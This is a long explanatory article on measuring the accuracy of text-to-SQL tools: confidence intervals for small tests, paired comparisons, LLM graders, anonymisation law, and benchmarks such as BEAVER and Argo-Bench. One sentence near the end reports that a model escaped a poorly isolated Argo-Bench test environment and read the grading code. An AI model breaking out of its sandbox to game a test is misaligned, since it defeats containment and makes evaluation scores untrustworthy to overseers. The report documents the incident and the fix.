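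The evidence is lacking partly because live questions have no gold query, so many firms may never measure accuracy after launch. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* proposes a language model judge that scores each answer from 0 to 100 using only the question, a reworded version of it, the SQL and rules the firm supplies. These scores could reveal a sudden drop in quality. But the judge isn't given the schema and is instructed to assume that every table and column exists, so it can't catch a query that uses an invented one.

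A firm could run a better study fairly simply by recording the tool's test score before launch and, a few months later, having the same experts grade a random sample of live questions on the same scale. The sample should include questions the tool declined and conversations users abandoned, because leaving them out would make the tool look more accurate than it is.

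## How much can fifty or a hundred questions show?

Even a test that closely matches real use can mislead by chance, because another fifty questions from the same managers would have produced a somewhat different score. Fifty questions are usually enough to uncover a common fault or to show that a tool falls far short of its public score, but they rarely show which of two good tools is better.

### Finding faults

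Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of the questions managers ask, and the firm picks *n* of their questions at random. Each question misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that at least one of them hits it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of questions affected (%) | Chance that the fault appears in 50 questions (%) | Chance in 100 questions (%) | Questions needed for a 95 percent chance |
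|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5 | Over 99.9 | 29 |
| 5 | 92 | 99 | 59 |
| 1 | 39 | 63 | 299 |

The chances of finding a fault are lower if a lucky match can hide it. But a firm that suspects a particular fault can write a question to test for it, and use random questions to look for faults nobody has thought of.

If none of the 50 answers contains a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be nearly 6 percent. At that rate, a test of 50 questions would show no serious errors about one time in 20. If 100 answers contain no serious errors, the equivalent upper limit is about 3 percent. One serious error in 50 answers is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.4 to 10 percent.

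### Estimating accuracy

If the wholesaler's tool answers 40 of 50 questions correctly, it scores 80 percent, but its accuracy on all the questions managers might ask could be higher or lower. A 95 percent confidence interval gives a plausible range. If the firm repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The Wilson interval works well for small tests:

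$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed score, *n* is the number of questions, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With 40 of 50 correct, the numerator is 0.838 ± 0.117 and the denominator is 1.077, so the interval runs from about 67 to 89 percent.

| Observed score (%) | 50 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
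|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46–72 | 50–69 | 56–64 |
| 80 | 67–89 | 71–87 | 76–83 |
| 90 | 79–96 | 83–94 | 87–92 |

Halving the width takes about four times as many questions.

These ranges are wide, but they can still show whether a public score holds for a firm's own questions, which is often what matters most to the firm. If the tool has a public score of 90 percent but gets 30 of the firm's 50 questions right, the interval is 46 to 72 percent, which rules out 90 percent as its true accuracy on those kinds of questions. A tool that was 90 percent accurate would score 30 or lower less than once in ten million tests. A score of 40 out of 50 only just rules out 90 percent. In InfoQ's account, fifty-odd questions were enough to show that Spider scores didn't apply to that company's data.

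Statisticians disagree somewhat about the formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the ordinary normal interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation works for thousands of questions but not for tens or hundreds. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals labelled 95 percent contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and then updates on the test results.

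The problem is worst near 0 and 100 percent. With 48 of 50 answers right, the normal interval extends past 100 percent. With 50 of 50 right, its width shrinks to zero, as if the tool could never fail, while the Wilson interval runs from 93 to 100 percent. But for the wholesaler's 40 out of 50, the normal interval is 69 to 91 percent, only about two points higher than Wilson's at each end. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared the methods on small samples from real benchmark results. With 50 questions, the normal interval contained the full benchmark's score 92.9 percent of the time, and the Wilson interval 95.8 percent. The Wilson interval is as easy to calculate, so there is little reason to use the normal one, but a firm that has used the normal interval for a middling score has made only a small error.

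### Choosing between two systems

Suppose the wholesaler tries two systems on the same 50 questions. System A gets 40 right and system B gets 34.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 32 | 8 |
| A wrong | 2 | 8 |

The 40 questions on which both succeed or both fail don't favor either system. The evidence comes from the other ten, which A wins 8 to 2. If the systems were equally good, each of those ten would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

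$$\frac{2\,(45+10+1)}{1024} \approx 0.11$$

This probability is the p-value. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, so A's lead of 12 percentage points could easily be luck. A split of 9 to 1 would have given a p-value of 0.02.

A p-value of 0.11 doesn't show that the systems are equally good either. If they cost the same, the wholesaler should probably choose A. But it shouldn't pay much extra for A or tell its managers that A has proved more accurate.

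Comparing two systems question by question (pairing) measures the difference between them more precisely than comparing their overall scores, because some questions are hard for both. In this example, the standard error of the difference is 6.2 points with pairing and 8.8 without it. Miller, Arawjo, and Bowyer and colleagues all recommend pairing, but they analyse the pairs differently.

| | Miller | Bowyer and colleagues | Arawjo |
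|---|---|---|---|
| One system's accuracy | Normal interval | Wilson or Bayesian interval | Wilson interval |
| Two systems, same questions | Normal interval for the average difference | Bayesian model of the pairs | Bonett–Price interval, with McNemar's mid-p test |
| Bootstrap, which resamples the test's own questions | Usually unnecessary | Advise against it on small tests | Advises against it below 100 questions |

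The Bonett–Price interval adds one imaginary question to each side of the disagreement, which steadies the result when disagreements are few. McNemar's mid-p test is the coin-toss calculation with half weight on the exact split observed, which makes it less conservative. For the wholesaler, the mid-p value is 0.065. The Bonett–Price interval for A's lead runs from about −1 to 24 points and the normal interval from just under 0 to 24, so A is not clearly ahead by any of these methods.

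Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about how to calculate intervals for small paired tests. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, every non-Bayesian method they tried on such tests produced intervals that were too narrow. Arawjo found that the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method, gave fewer false positives and ran much faster. Arawjo's result seems the better guide here because it comes from a direct comparison of the two methods and covers some very lopsided cases, such as one system winning every question on which the two systems differ.

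### How many questions a comparison needs

Miller also gives a formula for planning a comparison. To detect a true difference *δ* in 80 percent of tests, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, a firm needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,v}{\delta^2}$$

questions, where *v* is the variance of the difference between the two systems' results on a question. If the systems disagree on a fifth of the questions, as in the wholesaler's test, *v* is a little under 0.2.

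| True difference (percentage points) | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 12 | About 100 |
| 5 | About 620 |
| 2 | About 3,900 |

In Miller's own example, which uses a smaller variance, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, so the paper suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. A two-point gap is often noise even on a few thousand questions, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations. The last row is consistent with that warning.

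A small test can still detect a large difference. In the Intel study, the added help raised GPT-4.1's score from 13 to 27 out of 30. With the help, GPT-4.1 failed only three questions, so at most three answers can have gone from right to wrong. Even if all three did, the p-value would be below 0.003. Thirty questions were enough to show that the help worked on Intel's questions, but not to measure the gain precisely.

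Comparing many systems at once raises the risk that one will appear better than another by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's methods to more than two models for this reason. The 16 agents that Jin and colleagues retested on 100 corrected questions form 120 pairs. Even if all 16 were equally good, about six pairs would be expected to differ significantly at the 5 percent level. For small tests, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which widens each confidence interval so that all of them are likely to contain the true values. With five systems, and therefore ten pairs, it replaces each 95 percent interval with one of about 99.5 percent.

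### Questions about the same tables

All of these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Questions about the same tables often aren't, because one misunderstanding can cause several wrong answers. If the wholesaler's test has five questions about active customers, a tool that ignores status R may get all five wrong, so the five results provide little more information than one would.

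The design effect, a standard tool from survey research, measures the loss:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of questions in each group, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are. *ρ* is 0 when results in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 when the questions in a group always succeed or fail together. Dividing the total number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would measure accuracy just as precisely.

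Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on two public benchmarks. The first consists of school maths problems made from templates by changing details such as the numbers. Its *ρ* was about 0.74. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only about half the time. In the second benchmark, whose tasks come from 12 software projects, *ρ* was about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave a score only about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random would.

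Suppose the wholesaler's 50 questions cover ten business terms, with five questions on each. At the software benchmark's *ρ*, they would give about as much information as 44 independent questions, and at the maths benchmark's, about as much as 13. In the second case, a score of 80 percent would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 52 to 94 percent. Business questions probably fall between the two. Those that depend on the same undocumented code are more like the maths problems, while those that only use the same table may be closer to the software tasks.

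Grouping questions by term also makes faults harder to find. If a fault affects 5 percent of business terms and spoils every question about them, a test with ten terms has a 40 percent chance of revealing it, however many questions cover each term. Fifty questions on fifty different terms would have a 92 percent chance.

Miller corrects for grouping with clustered standard errors, which use the test's own results to estimate how strongly results within a group are correlated. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. But a small test may have too few groups for the method to work. Bowyer and colleagues found that the corrected confidence intervals were still too narrow on small tests, and recommend a Bayesian model that includes the groups. Qiu tried a related correction that resamples whole groups. Its 95 percent intervals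 contained the true score 85 percent of the time when the groups were ten templates, and 53 percent of the time when they were two software projects.

Qiu estimates *ρ* from earlier results. On the software benchmark, published results from three other systems worked nearly as well for this as results from ten. The wholesaler could do the same with tools it has already tried on its questions, though *ρ* varies between systems. Covering more terms, with fewer questions on each, would be better still. With 20 maths templates, doubling the problems per template from five to ten would have reduced the variation in scores by only about 2 percent. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, also recommends diverse questions, so that a quirk shared by many questions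 is less likely to affect the result.

### Running the same questions again

A model may write a different query each time it receives the same question, so running the test several times reduces one source of chance. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions are in the test. Miller separates the two:

$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)$$

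*K* is the number of runs per question. *V*₍questions₎ measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and *V*₍runs₎ measures how much its result varies on the same question. More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions, so *V*₍questions₎ is 1/12 and *V*₍runs₎ is 1/6. Running 50 questions ten times each gives 500 answers, but the resulting score is only as precise as one from 125 different questions answered once. Even with unlimited runs, it would be only as precise as one from 150 questions answered once.

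Repeating a question adds even less information when a model nearly always passes it or nearly always fails it, and GPT-4's results on the 43-question insurance test were close to that pattern. The number of runs can also be misleading. Bodo's system got all 220 runs right on dbt Labs' version of that test, but that version had only 11 questions. Treating the runs as 220 independent questions would give a Wilson interval of 98 to 100 percent, while 11 correct answers out of 11 give an interval of 74 to 100 percent. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

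A firm might try to avoid the variation by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Miller advises against doing this just to steady the score, because it can change the model's accuracy. In one worked example, removing the randomness raises true accuracy from 67 to 75 percent. The test should use the same setting the managers will use.

Repeated runs are much more useful if the firm cares only about the questions in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. If the wholesaler wants the tool only to produce the same 50 reports every month, the firm can measure its accuracy on them as precisely as it likes by adding runs. But managers usually ask new questions,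 and the wider interval applies to those. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set while the evidence that they differ on similar questions remains weak.

### Errors that an interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn, so it doesn't correct for a biased choice of questions. In the earlier example of lookups, reports and metrics, a test with the wrong mix gave 65 percent instead of 81. With 500 such questions, the interval would be about 61 to 69 percent, and the larger test would just make the firm more confident in the wrong figure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, points out that people who report 18 passes out of 20 almost never care about those 20 items, only about what the items predict.

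Five wrong gold queries in a test of 50 can also shift a score by up to ten points. Comparing two systems on the same questions doesn't necessarily cancel this error, because one system may make the same mistakes as the annotator and be marked correct. Rechecking every gold query will help more than using a better statistical formula.

If a language model grades the answers, its mistakes also affect the interval. Arawjo found that tests on uncorrected judge scores can produce false findings even when the judge agrees closely with humans. For pass-or-fail grades, closer agreement reduced this risk but did not remove it. Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which uses human grades on a random sample of answers to correct the judge's scores. Suppose a judge passes 80 percent of 200 answers, and experts regrade a random 50 of them. If the judge passed 82 percent of those 50 and the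 experts passed 72 percent, the judge's pass rate on the sample was ten points too high. The simplest form of the method subtracts those ten points from the judge's overall pass rate, giving an estimate of 70 percent for all 200 answers.

The interval around that 70 percent has to allow for the small number of human grades. If the judge is moderately good, with scores that have a squared correlation of 0.4 with the experts', combining its scores with the human grades gives an estimate about as precise as the firm would get from one and a half times as many human grades alone. Arawjo advises against using the judge at all if the squared correlation is below 0.2.

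## How do confidentiality and ethics shape the tests?

The most useful test questions for a firm come from its own staff and are answered from its own tables. Many firms can't show outsiders the questions or the tables, so researchers often work with substitutes. Outsiders can also rarely check the scores that firms report from tests on their own data.

### What a query reveals without any rows

Rows about people are not the only sensitive part of a database. Suppose the wholesaler's personnel department runs this query:

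```sql
SELECT site, SUM(salary) AS saving
FROM staff
WHERE redundancy_wave = 2
  AND sick_days_12m > 15
  AND surname <> 'Okafor'
GROUP BY site;
```

Someone who has never seen the staff table can still learn a lot from it.

| Part of the query | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|
| The column name `redundancy_wave` and the value 2 | The firm has planned at least two rounds of redundancies |
| The condition on `sick_days_12m` | Someone is checking which of the people affected have been ill |
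| The definition of `saving` | The firm counts salaries but not severance pay |
| The typed value `Okafor` | A person of that name probably works there and is getting special treatment |

Deleting the name would protect Okafor but leave the plan visible. Renaming the column would hide the plan, but the original column names help make a test realistic. The same request in ordinary language would reveal just as much.

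The company that supplies the model may learn confidential details about a database. *MaskSQL* (Abedini, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who asks how many HIV-positive patients a hospital admitted. The provider never sees a patient's record, but it learns that the hospital has a patients table with a column called `hiv_status`. The paper also mentions an attack in which an outsider reconstructs a private schema by sending carefully chosen questions to a text-to-SQL system.

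### What counts as anonymous?

Data protection law protects people, so it covers what the firm records about Okafor but not the firm's business plans as such. The firm has to protect its plans in other ways, such as by contract and by limiting who can see them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains the difference in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). Under the draft, data is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if nobody relevant is reasonably likely to be able to identify that person.

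Both conditions cover more data than they seem to. A car's service record relates to the mechanic if the garage could use it to judge the mechanic's productivity. The wholesaler's orders would relate to its sales staff in the same way if the table recorded who made each sale. A site, a job title and a starting date may be enough to identify an employee without a name. Aggregate results can also expose people, since a gold query for the average salary at each site reveals an individual's pay if one site has a single employee.

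Data counts as anonymous only if the risk of identifying someone is insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. The European Data Protection Board proposes checking whether someone could isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer facts about the person. Detailed rows with many columns, which are common in data warehouses, are generally the easiest to re-identify.

Pseudonymisation is a weaker measure. It replaces names with codes, but someone keeps the key or other information that connects the codes to people. A legal commentary on Mondaq quotes an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who said that pseudonymisation reduces the risk of re-identification but does not make data anonymous. The court ruled in September 2025, in a case about coded comments from a failed bank's shareholders that an EU agency had sent to Deloitte. PPC Land reports that the court held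 that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

The answer therefore depends on who receives the data. If the wholesaler shares coded staff records for a test, the EDPB's examples suggest the following:

| Recipient | Whose ability to identify people matters |
|---|---|
| A testing company that works on the wholesaler's instructions | The wholesaler's, so the records are still personal data |
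| A university doing independent research | The university's |
| Anyone, through a public download | That of everyone likely to get the data, including investigative journalists |

Public benchmarks are in the last row, where the standard is hardest to meet. A licence that forbids users to identify people helps only a little, because the EDPB does not treat a ban in a contract as equivalent to a ban in law. Re-identification also tends to get easier as technology improves and more data becomes available, and a benchmark's makers can't recall copies already downloaded. If even one person in the data remains identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the makers separate the identifiable part from the rest.

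### How BEAVER used private query logs

BEAVER, on which the best published scores are still low, comes from three private data warehouses. Because of security rules, Chen and colleagues could get only one month of query logs and reports from these organisations, and 254 usable queries remained after manual review. A single month may miss yearly reports and other seasonal work.

In every public version, the team anonymises individual values in the tables and queries to remove anything that identifies a person. This does not hide the organisations. For example, the sample question about the Stata building points to MIT, where most of the team works. A university may not mind, but a company might not want competitors to recognise its data warehouse.

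Anonymisation can also damage a database. If a program replaces Birch & Co's customer number with 7 in the wholesaler's customers table and 9 in its orders table, the join no longer finds Birch's orders. If it gives Birch and Cedar the same new number, the primary key is no longer unique. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) warn about this kind of damage in *Argo-Bench*, a benchmark built on a simulated company. They cite another team's finding that an early release of BEAVER had repeated primary keys and some questions with an empty gold query. Anonymisation could have caused the repeated keys, but the paper does not show that it did.

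Because 254 queries make a small benchmark, Chen and colleagues added synthetic ones in four steps:

1. They removed table names, column names and values from pieces of the real queries. They then deleted duplicates and kept the frequent patterns, which left 594 templates.
2. GPT-5.2 filled in the simplest templates with tables and columns drawn at random from the databases, excluding combinations that could not be joined.
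3. GPT-5.2 combined these simple queries into more complex ones, with at most two levels of nesting or chaining.
4. Experts reviewed the queries at each stage, before GPT-5.2 built on them.

The first step might reduce the wholesaler's query about active customers to a template that adds up one column across two joined tables. The second step might turn that template into a query for the total weight of parcels sent from each depot. The new query would be valid and have a realistic structure, but perhaps nobody at the firm has ever wanted to know the answer. Keeping only frequent templates also removes unusual queries, which may cause the most trouble.

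The process produced 8,874 synthetic queries, or 97 percent of the benchmark. To check them, Chen and colleagues compared four methods on the real and synthetic parts, averaging each method's accuracy over seven models.

| Method | Synthetic queries (%) | Real queries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReFoRCE | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Plain prompt with examples | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| DIN-SQL | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| DAIL-SQL | 3.6 | 3.1 |

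The four methods rank in the same order on both parts, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. This is decent evidence that the synthetic queries can be used to distinguish good methods from poor ones. It is weaker evidence when methods score similarly, since the gap between DIN-SQL and DAIL-SQL on the real queries is about half a question per model.

The similar accuracy levels are weaker evidence than the ranking, because they depend on how many simple queries the makers included. ReFoRCE solved 32 percent of the simple synthetic queries, which make up about an eighth of the total. If simple queries made up half, its synthetic score would be about 19 percent, more than twice its score on the real queries. The check also can't show that employees would ask these questions, or that the ranking would hold at another company.

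### Other substitutes for private data

Other test makers have avoided publishing private logs altogether. Each approach gives up something different.

| Approach | Example | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | Spider 2.0 | Data that anyone can inspect | One company's private rules and codes |
| Standard industry schema with invented rows | The insurance test | Realistic tables and joins | The firm's own changes to the schema, and realistic values |
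| Questions generated from job roles | A test on a private sales database | The firm's real schema | Users' own wording |
| Simulated company | Argo-Bench | A known right answer for every question | Problems that nobody thought to simulate |
| Controlled access to real records | EHRSQL | Real records without direct identifiers | Easy access for outside checkers |
| Private testing with only scores released | Baidu's business questions | Real questions, tables and codes | Almost any chance for outsiders to check |

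Public data is the easiest to share, but models may already have been trained on it. Tomitsuka and colleagues report that two thirds of the questions in Spider 2.0-Snow use public BigQuery datasets and another quarter use sample databases, and that tutorials and textbooks describe these schemas. More than a third of the benchmark's 152 databases appear in only one question, so it hardly tests whether an agent can become familiar with one company's data. The top score on Spider 2.0-Snow had reached 96.7 percent by late September 2026.

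EHRSQL, the benchmark based on questions from hospital staff, uses patient records that researchers can get only after completing training and signing an agreement. This still allows outside checks, but only by people who qualify. Restricting access can also affect how the law treats the data, because the EDPB counts effective and permanent limits on access among the factors that determine whether someone could identify a person.

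### Questions generated from job roles

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Business Logic-Driven Text-to-SQL Data Synthesis for Business Intelligence*, start with the people who might ask a question, whereas BEAVER's synthetic queries start with SQL patterns. They used a private Salesforce database with 710 tables. They used GPT-5 to generate 20 sales jobs, five work situations for each job, such as a weekly review of expected deals, and tasks for each situation. A sales expert reviewed the results. For 20 of these situations, the system then selected relevant tables, wrote queries and turned them into 240 questions.

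Two language models rated the realism of 100 sampled questions. Gemini 3 Pro gave them 98.4 percent, compared with 78.9 and 43.8 percent for questions from two earlier generators that did not start from jobs. The large gap suggests that starting from a job makes questions more realistic. But the scale makes scores look high, because even a question rated "poor" on every criterion would get 25 percent.

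The judges also rewarded business language and natural expression. The study of 80 students found that real users often leave out details or make spelling mistakes, so a question can score well because it is neater than what a manager would type. The system wrote each question from a finished query and tried to include all the query's conditions, which removes much of the ambiguity found in real questions.

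The best model tested in January 2026 got 42.86 percent of the most complex questions right. Some of its apparent errors may come from faults in the answer key. Gemini rated the match between questions and queries at 98.6 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated it at 90.9 percent, and outsiders can't tell which rating is more accurate without access to the database.

### A simulated company

Argo-Bench, from October 2026, avoids private data by inventing the whole company. Tomitsuka and colleagues at the company TextQL simulated a food delivery platform in New York City. Its database has 235 tables and records 81 million orders from 2024. They took restaurants and addresses from public records and used other public datasets for patterns such as travel times. They adjusted the simulation to match totals that real delivery companies report to the city. In 13 of 16 quarterly comparisons, the simulation's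 per-delivery figures were within 5 percent of the reported ones.

The main advantage of simulation is a reliable answer key. The simulator records facts such as which couriers stole orders, so the key doesn't depend on an annotator reading the data correctly. The simulation can also contain hidden rules like the wholesaler's status R. In one task, an agent has to separate members of a discount scheme from other customers. A member whose card is declined loses the benefits after seven days, but the contract stays on record for weeks. Agents produced the right table in only three runs, by working out membership from billing records and checking it against actual orders. In another 24 runs, they relied on the contract dates and failed.

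The simulated company's database is tidier than a real one, however, with no abandoned tables that overlap with current ones and no figures that disagree between tables. Three consultants who helped design the schema called this tidiness the biggest difference from their customers' systems. Tomitsuka and colleagues left such conflicts out on purpose, because they would make the right answer depend on undocumented conventions. Leaving them out makes grading fairer but removes a common source of failure in real companies.

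The strongest of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8 percent of the 210 tasks. Many tasks also require a forecast or a decision, such as which accounts to ban, so this score is not comparable with execution accuracy. Tomitsuka and colleagues say that the benchmark compares agents and does not estimate how well they would do on a real company's data.

A simulation can still affect real businesses. Most of the restaurants in Argo-Bench are real, but the simulator assigned some of them invented roles in fraud. In the public version, the team gave those restaurants fictional names and checked that no real restaurant in the city used those names. It left the addresses unchanged because the simulated deliveries depend on them. Someone could therefore look up an address, find the real restaurant and wrongly connect it with fraud, although the team states that the roles do not describe real businesses.

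### Sending a test to an outside model

A firm that keeps its test private may still have to send it to a model provider, because the strongest models usually run on the provider's computers. The provider then receives the questions and at least part of the schema. If the provider later trains models on them, the test is also contaminated.

Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau faced this problem early on, in *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They tested OpenAI's Codex on Spider's public development questions but not on its hidden test set, because that would have meant sending the hidden set to OpenAI, which might then have used it to retrain Codex.

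Testing on the public questions protected the hidden ones but made the result harder to interpret, because Codex might have seen the public questions in training. Rajkumar and colleagues therefore looked for signs of memorisation. They gave Codex exact fragments of the published file, and it failed to reproduce the rest. Its queries also never used the table labels T1 and T2, which are common in the gold queries. Both findings are evidence against memorisation, but neither rules out contamination.

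Providers' terms vary by product and can change, so a firm should check whether the current terms for the service it plans to use let the provider train on its prompts, how long the provider keeps them and whether the provider's staff can read them. A promise not to train on prompts reduces the risk of contamination, but the provider may still store them. Under the EDPB's draft, replacing names with codes would not solve the legal problem if the provider only processes the data on the firm's behalf. A firm can avoid sending anything out by running an open model on its own computers, but the result won't show how well a provider's model would have done.

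### How much accuracy does hiding data cost?

As a precaution, a firm can send the model the schema without any rows. When Rajkumar and colleagues tested this on Spider, Codex scored 59.9 percent with only the table definitions and 67.0 percent with three rows from each table added to the prompt. With ten rows, the score fell to 63.3 percent. Codex is long out of date, but the experiment shows that withholding rows can reduce accuracy and that a few rows may provide most of the benefit. For a test, a firm could invent these rows, as long as they use the same codes and formats as the real ones.

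MaskSQL, a system by Abedini and colleagues, also hides names and values. A small model on the user's computer first matches the words of a question to tables, columns and values. A program then replaces those words with symbols, so the question about HIV-positive patients becomes "How many T1 did the V1 T3 with C3 as V2?" The outside model writes a query with these symbols, and the local system restores the names and corrects errors.

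On 300 complex questions from BIRD, MaskSQL did better than leading systems built on small local models and came close to systems that send everything to a large model. Any sensitive word that the small local model misses still goes to the large model unchanged. In these experiments, the system kept only the four most relevant tables for each question. A firm would have to raise that limit for questions like the hardest ones in the insurance test, which need more than four tables.

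In other experiments, the effect of hiding names varied. Unreadable names clearly hurt the performance of the older models that Luoma and Kumar tested, but hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro when Khoeurn and colleagues let it look up what the names referred to. However, that lookup included descriptions of business terms, which can be as sensitive as the names.

Masking also changes what a test measures. If the wholesaler masks its question about active customers, the small local model has to connect "active" with `cust_stat_cd` before the outside model receives anything, so the score depends on both models. A firm that plans to use masking every day should test with it, but other firms will learn little from a masked test about how the outside model handles their schemas.

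Confidentiality inside a firm can also affect grading. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that lets employees query only the tables they have permission to use. If an employee lacks access to a table, the agent points this out or uses another one. Suppose the wholesaler's northern sales manager can see only northern customers. The right query for that manager returns a smaller total than the same query run by an analyst with full access, and a simple grader that expects the analyst's total would mark the manager's result wrong. The firm should therefore run each gold query with the permissions of the person who would ask the question.

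### Duties to users and annotators

Questions in a log can be personal data too. An employee might ask about sick pay or look up a colleague's salary, and a record of failed questions could show a manager which employees don't understand the sales figures. The wholesaler should decide in advance who can read the log and rule out its use in performance reviews.

A firm should also tell users at the start if it plans to share their questions. In the case about the bank's shareholders, the court held that the agency had to name the recipients when it collected the comments, even if the data might be anonymous to those recipients. A firm that collects questions for two years and only then decides to send them to an outside tester may be too late to give proper notice.

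Consent is one possible basis for using the questions. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* summarises the EDPB's separate guidelines on scientific research, which allow researchers to combine broad consent with consent for individual projects once the purposes are known. Consent is more doubtful at work, where employees may not feel free to refuse their employer. It can also bias the test, because people with sensitive questions are probably the most likely to opt out. The firm should at least compare the departments and kinds of questions in the final set with those in the full log.

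Universities usually require an ethics board to approve research on people. A company testing its own tool may have no such board, even though its employees have more to lose than students in an experiment. Someone outside the team that builds the tool could review the test plan instead, preferably before anyone starts collecting questions.

Annotators also deserve fair treatment, and their workload affects the quality of the answer key. At least two graduate students and two database administrators examined each question in BEAVER. If all 9,128 questions received this review, the twelve annotators carried out at least 36,500 checks, or about 3,000 each. At five minutes per check, that would be about 250 hours per person, not counting time spent writing questions and labeling the steps in each query. Tired reviewers are more likely to miss mistakes, and students may find it hard to refuse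 work on a project their supervisor leads.

Fair pay for annotators should cover training and qualifying tests as well as finished items. Paying only for items on which annotators agree rewards them for guessing what the others will write instead of reporting ambiguous questions. Annotators who work with real records also need to know what they may see and what they must keep secret.

### Results that outsiders can't check

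OpenAI has a detailed internal test for its data agent but has published no scores from it. According to Xu and colleagues, the agent serves a company with about 70,000 datasets. Each test item pairs a question with a gold query that a person wrote. A grader compares the agent's SQL and results with those of the gold query, allows for harmless differences such as an extra column, and gives a score with an explanation. OpenAI runs these tests continuously during development to catch drops in quality.

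In September 2026, OpenAI launched a version of its internal data agent for other companies. Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, reports that OpenAI didn't publish an accuracy figure for it. Arpan Shah, a general manager at OpenAI, told Kerner that the company compares the product's results with those of its own data tools to confirm that they are equally good. Unless buyers know how accurate the internal tools are, they can't tell from this comparison how accurate the product is. The internal agent draws on past queries, notes from experts and the code that creates each table, so a customer without such material might get worse results.

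The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026), gives usage figures instead. Nearly all of OpenAI's product team and more than two thirds of its sales and marketing staff use data agents to analyse company data. This suggests that they find the agents helpful, but it is poor evidence of accuracy, since far more users in LinkedIn's survey found the chatbot's queries usable than found them correct.

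OpenAI has good reasons to keep such a test private. Publishing the questions and gold queries would reveal which figures the company watches and how it calculates them, and other developers could train their models on the test. A score from OpenAI's data might also mislead customers whose data is very different.

But keeping a test private also hides its mistakes. Jin and colleagues could audit BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow because they had access to the questions, queries and databases. A private answer key may well have as many errors, and outsiders cannot find them. A company can also run several tests and report only the one that makes its product look best.

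These reasons justify withholding the questions and the data, but not the results. A company could publish its score, along with the number of questions, how it chose them, how it graded the answers and which model it tested, without revealing any column names. A breakdown by type of question would help buyers more than the overall score.

An outside auditor could make such a score more credible. The auditor would work on the company's systems, check a random sample of gold queries, rerun the test and publish the error rate with the score. The company should commit to publication before it sees the result, and the auditor's fee should not depend on that result. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but they would no longer rely entirely on the company that sells the product.

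As another compromise, Argo-Bench publishes one simulated company with its tasks and keeps a second, with different customers and answers, for official scores. Outsiders can study the public version, and a system can't earn a high official score by memorising it. However, the simulator and grading programs are secret, so outsiders can't fully check the official scores. The answers must also be kept from the models being tested. During development, one model escaped from a poorly isolated test environment and read the grading code. The team then isolated the environment properly for the final runs.

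Buyers can also test models themselves. ClickHouse designed its benchmark so that any company can use its own questions and data warehouse. The benchmark reruns the same questions on a fixed copy of the data. Two companies can't compare scores because their questions differ, but each can compare several models on its own data without publishing any of it.
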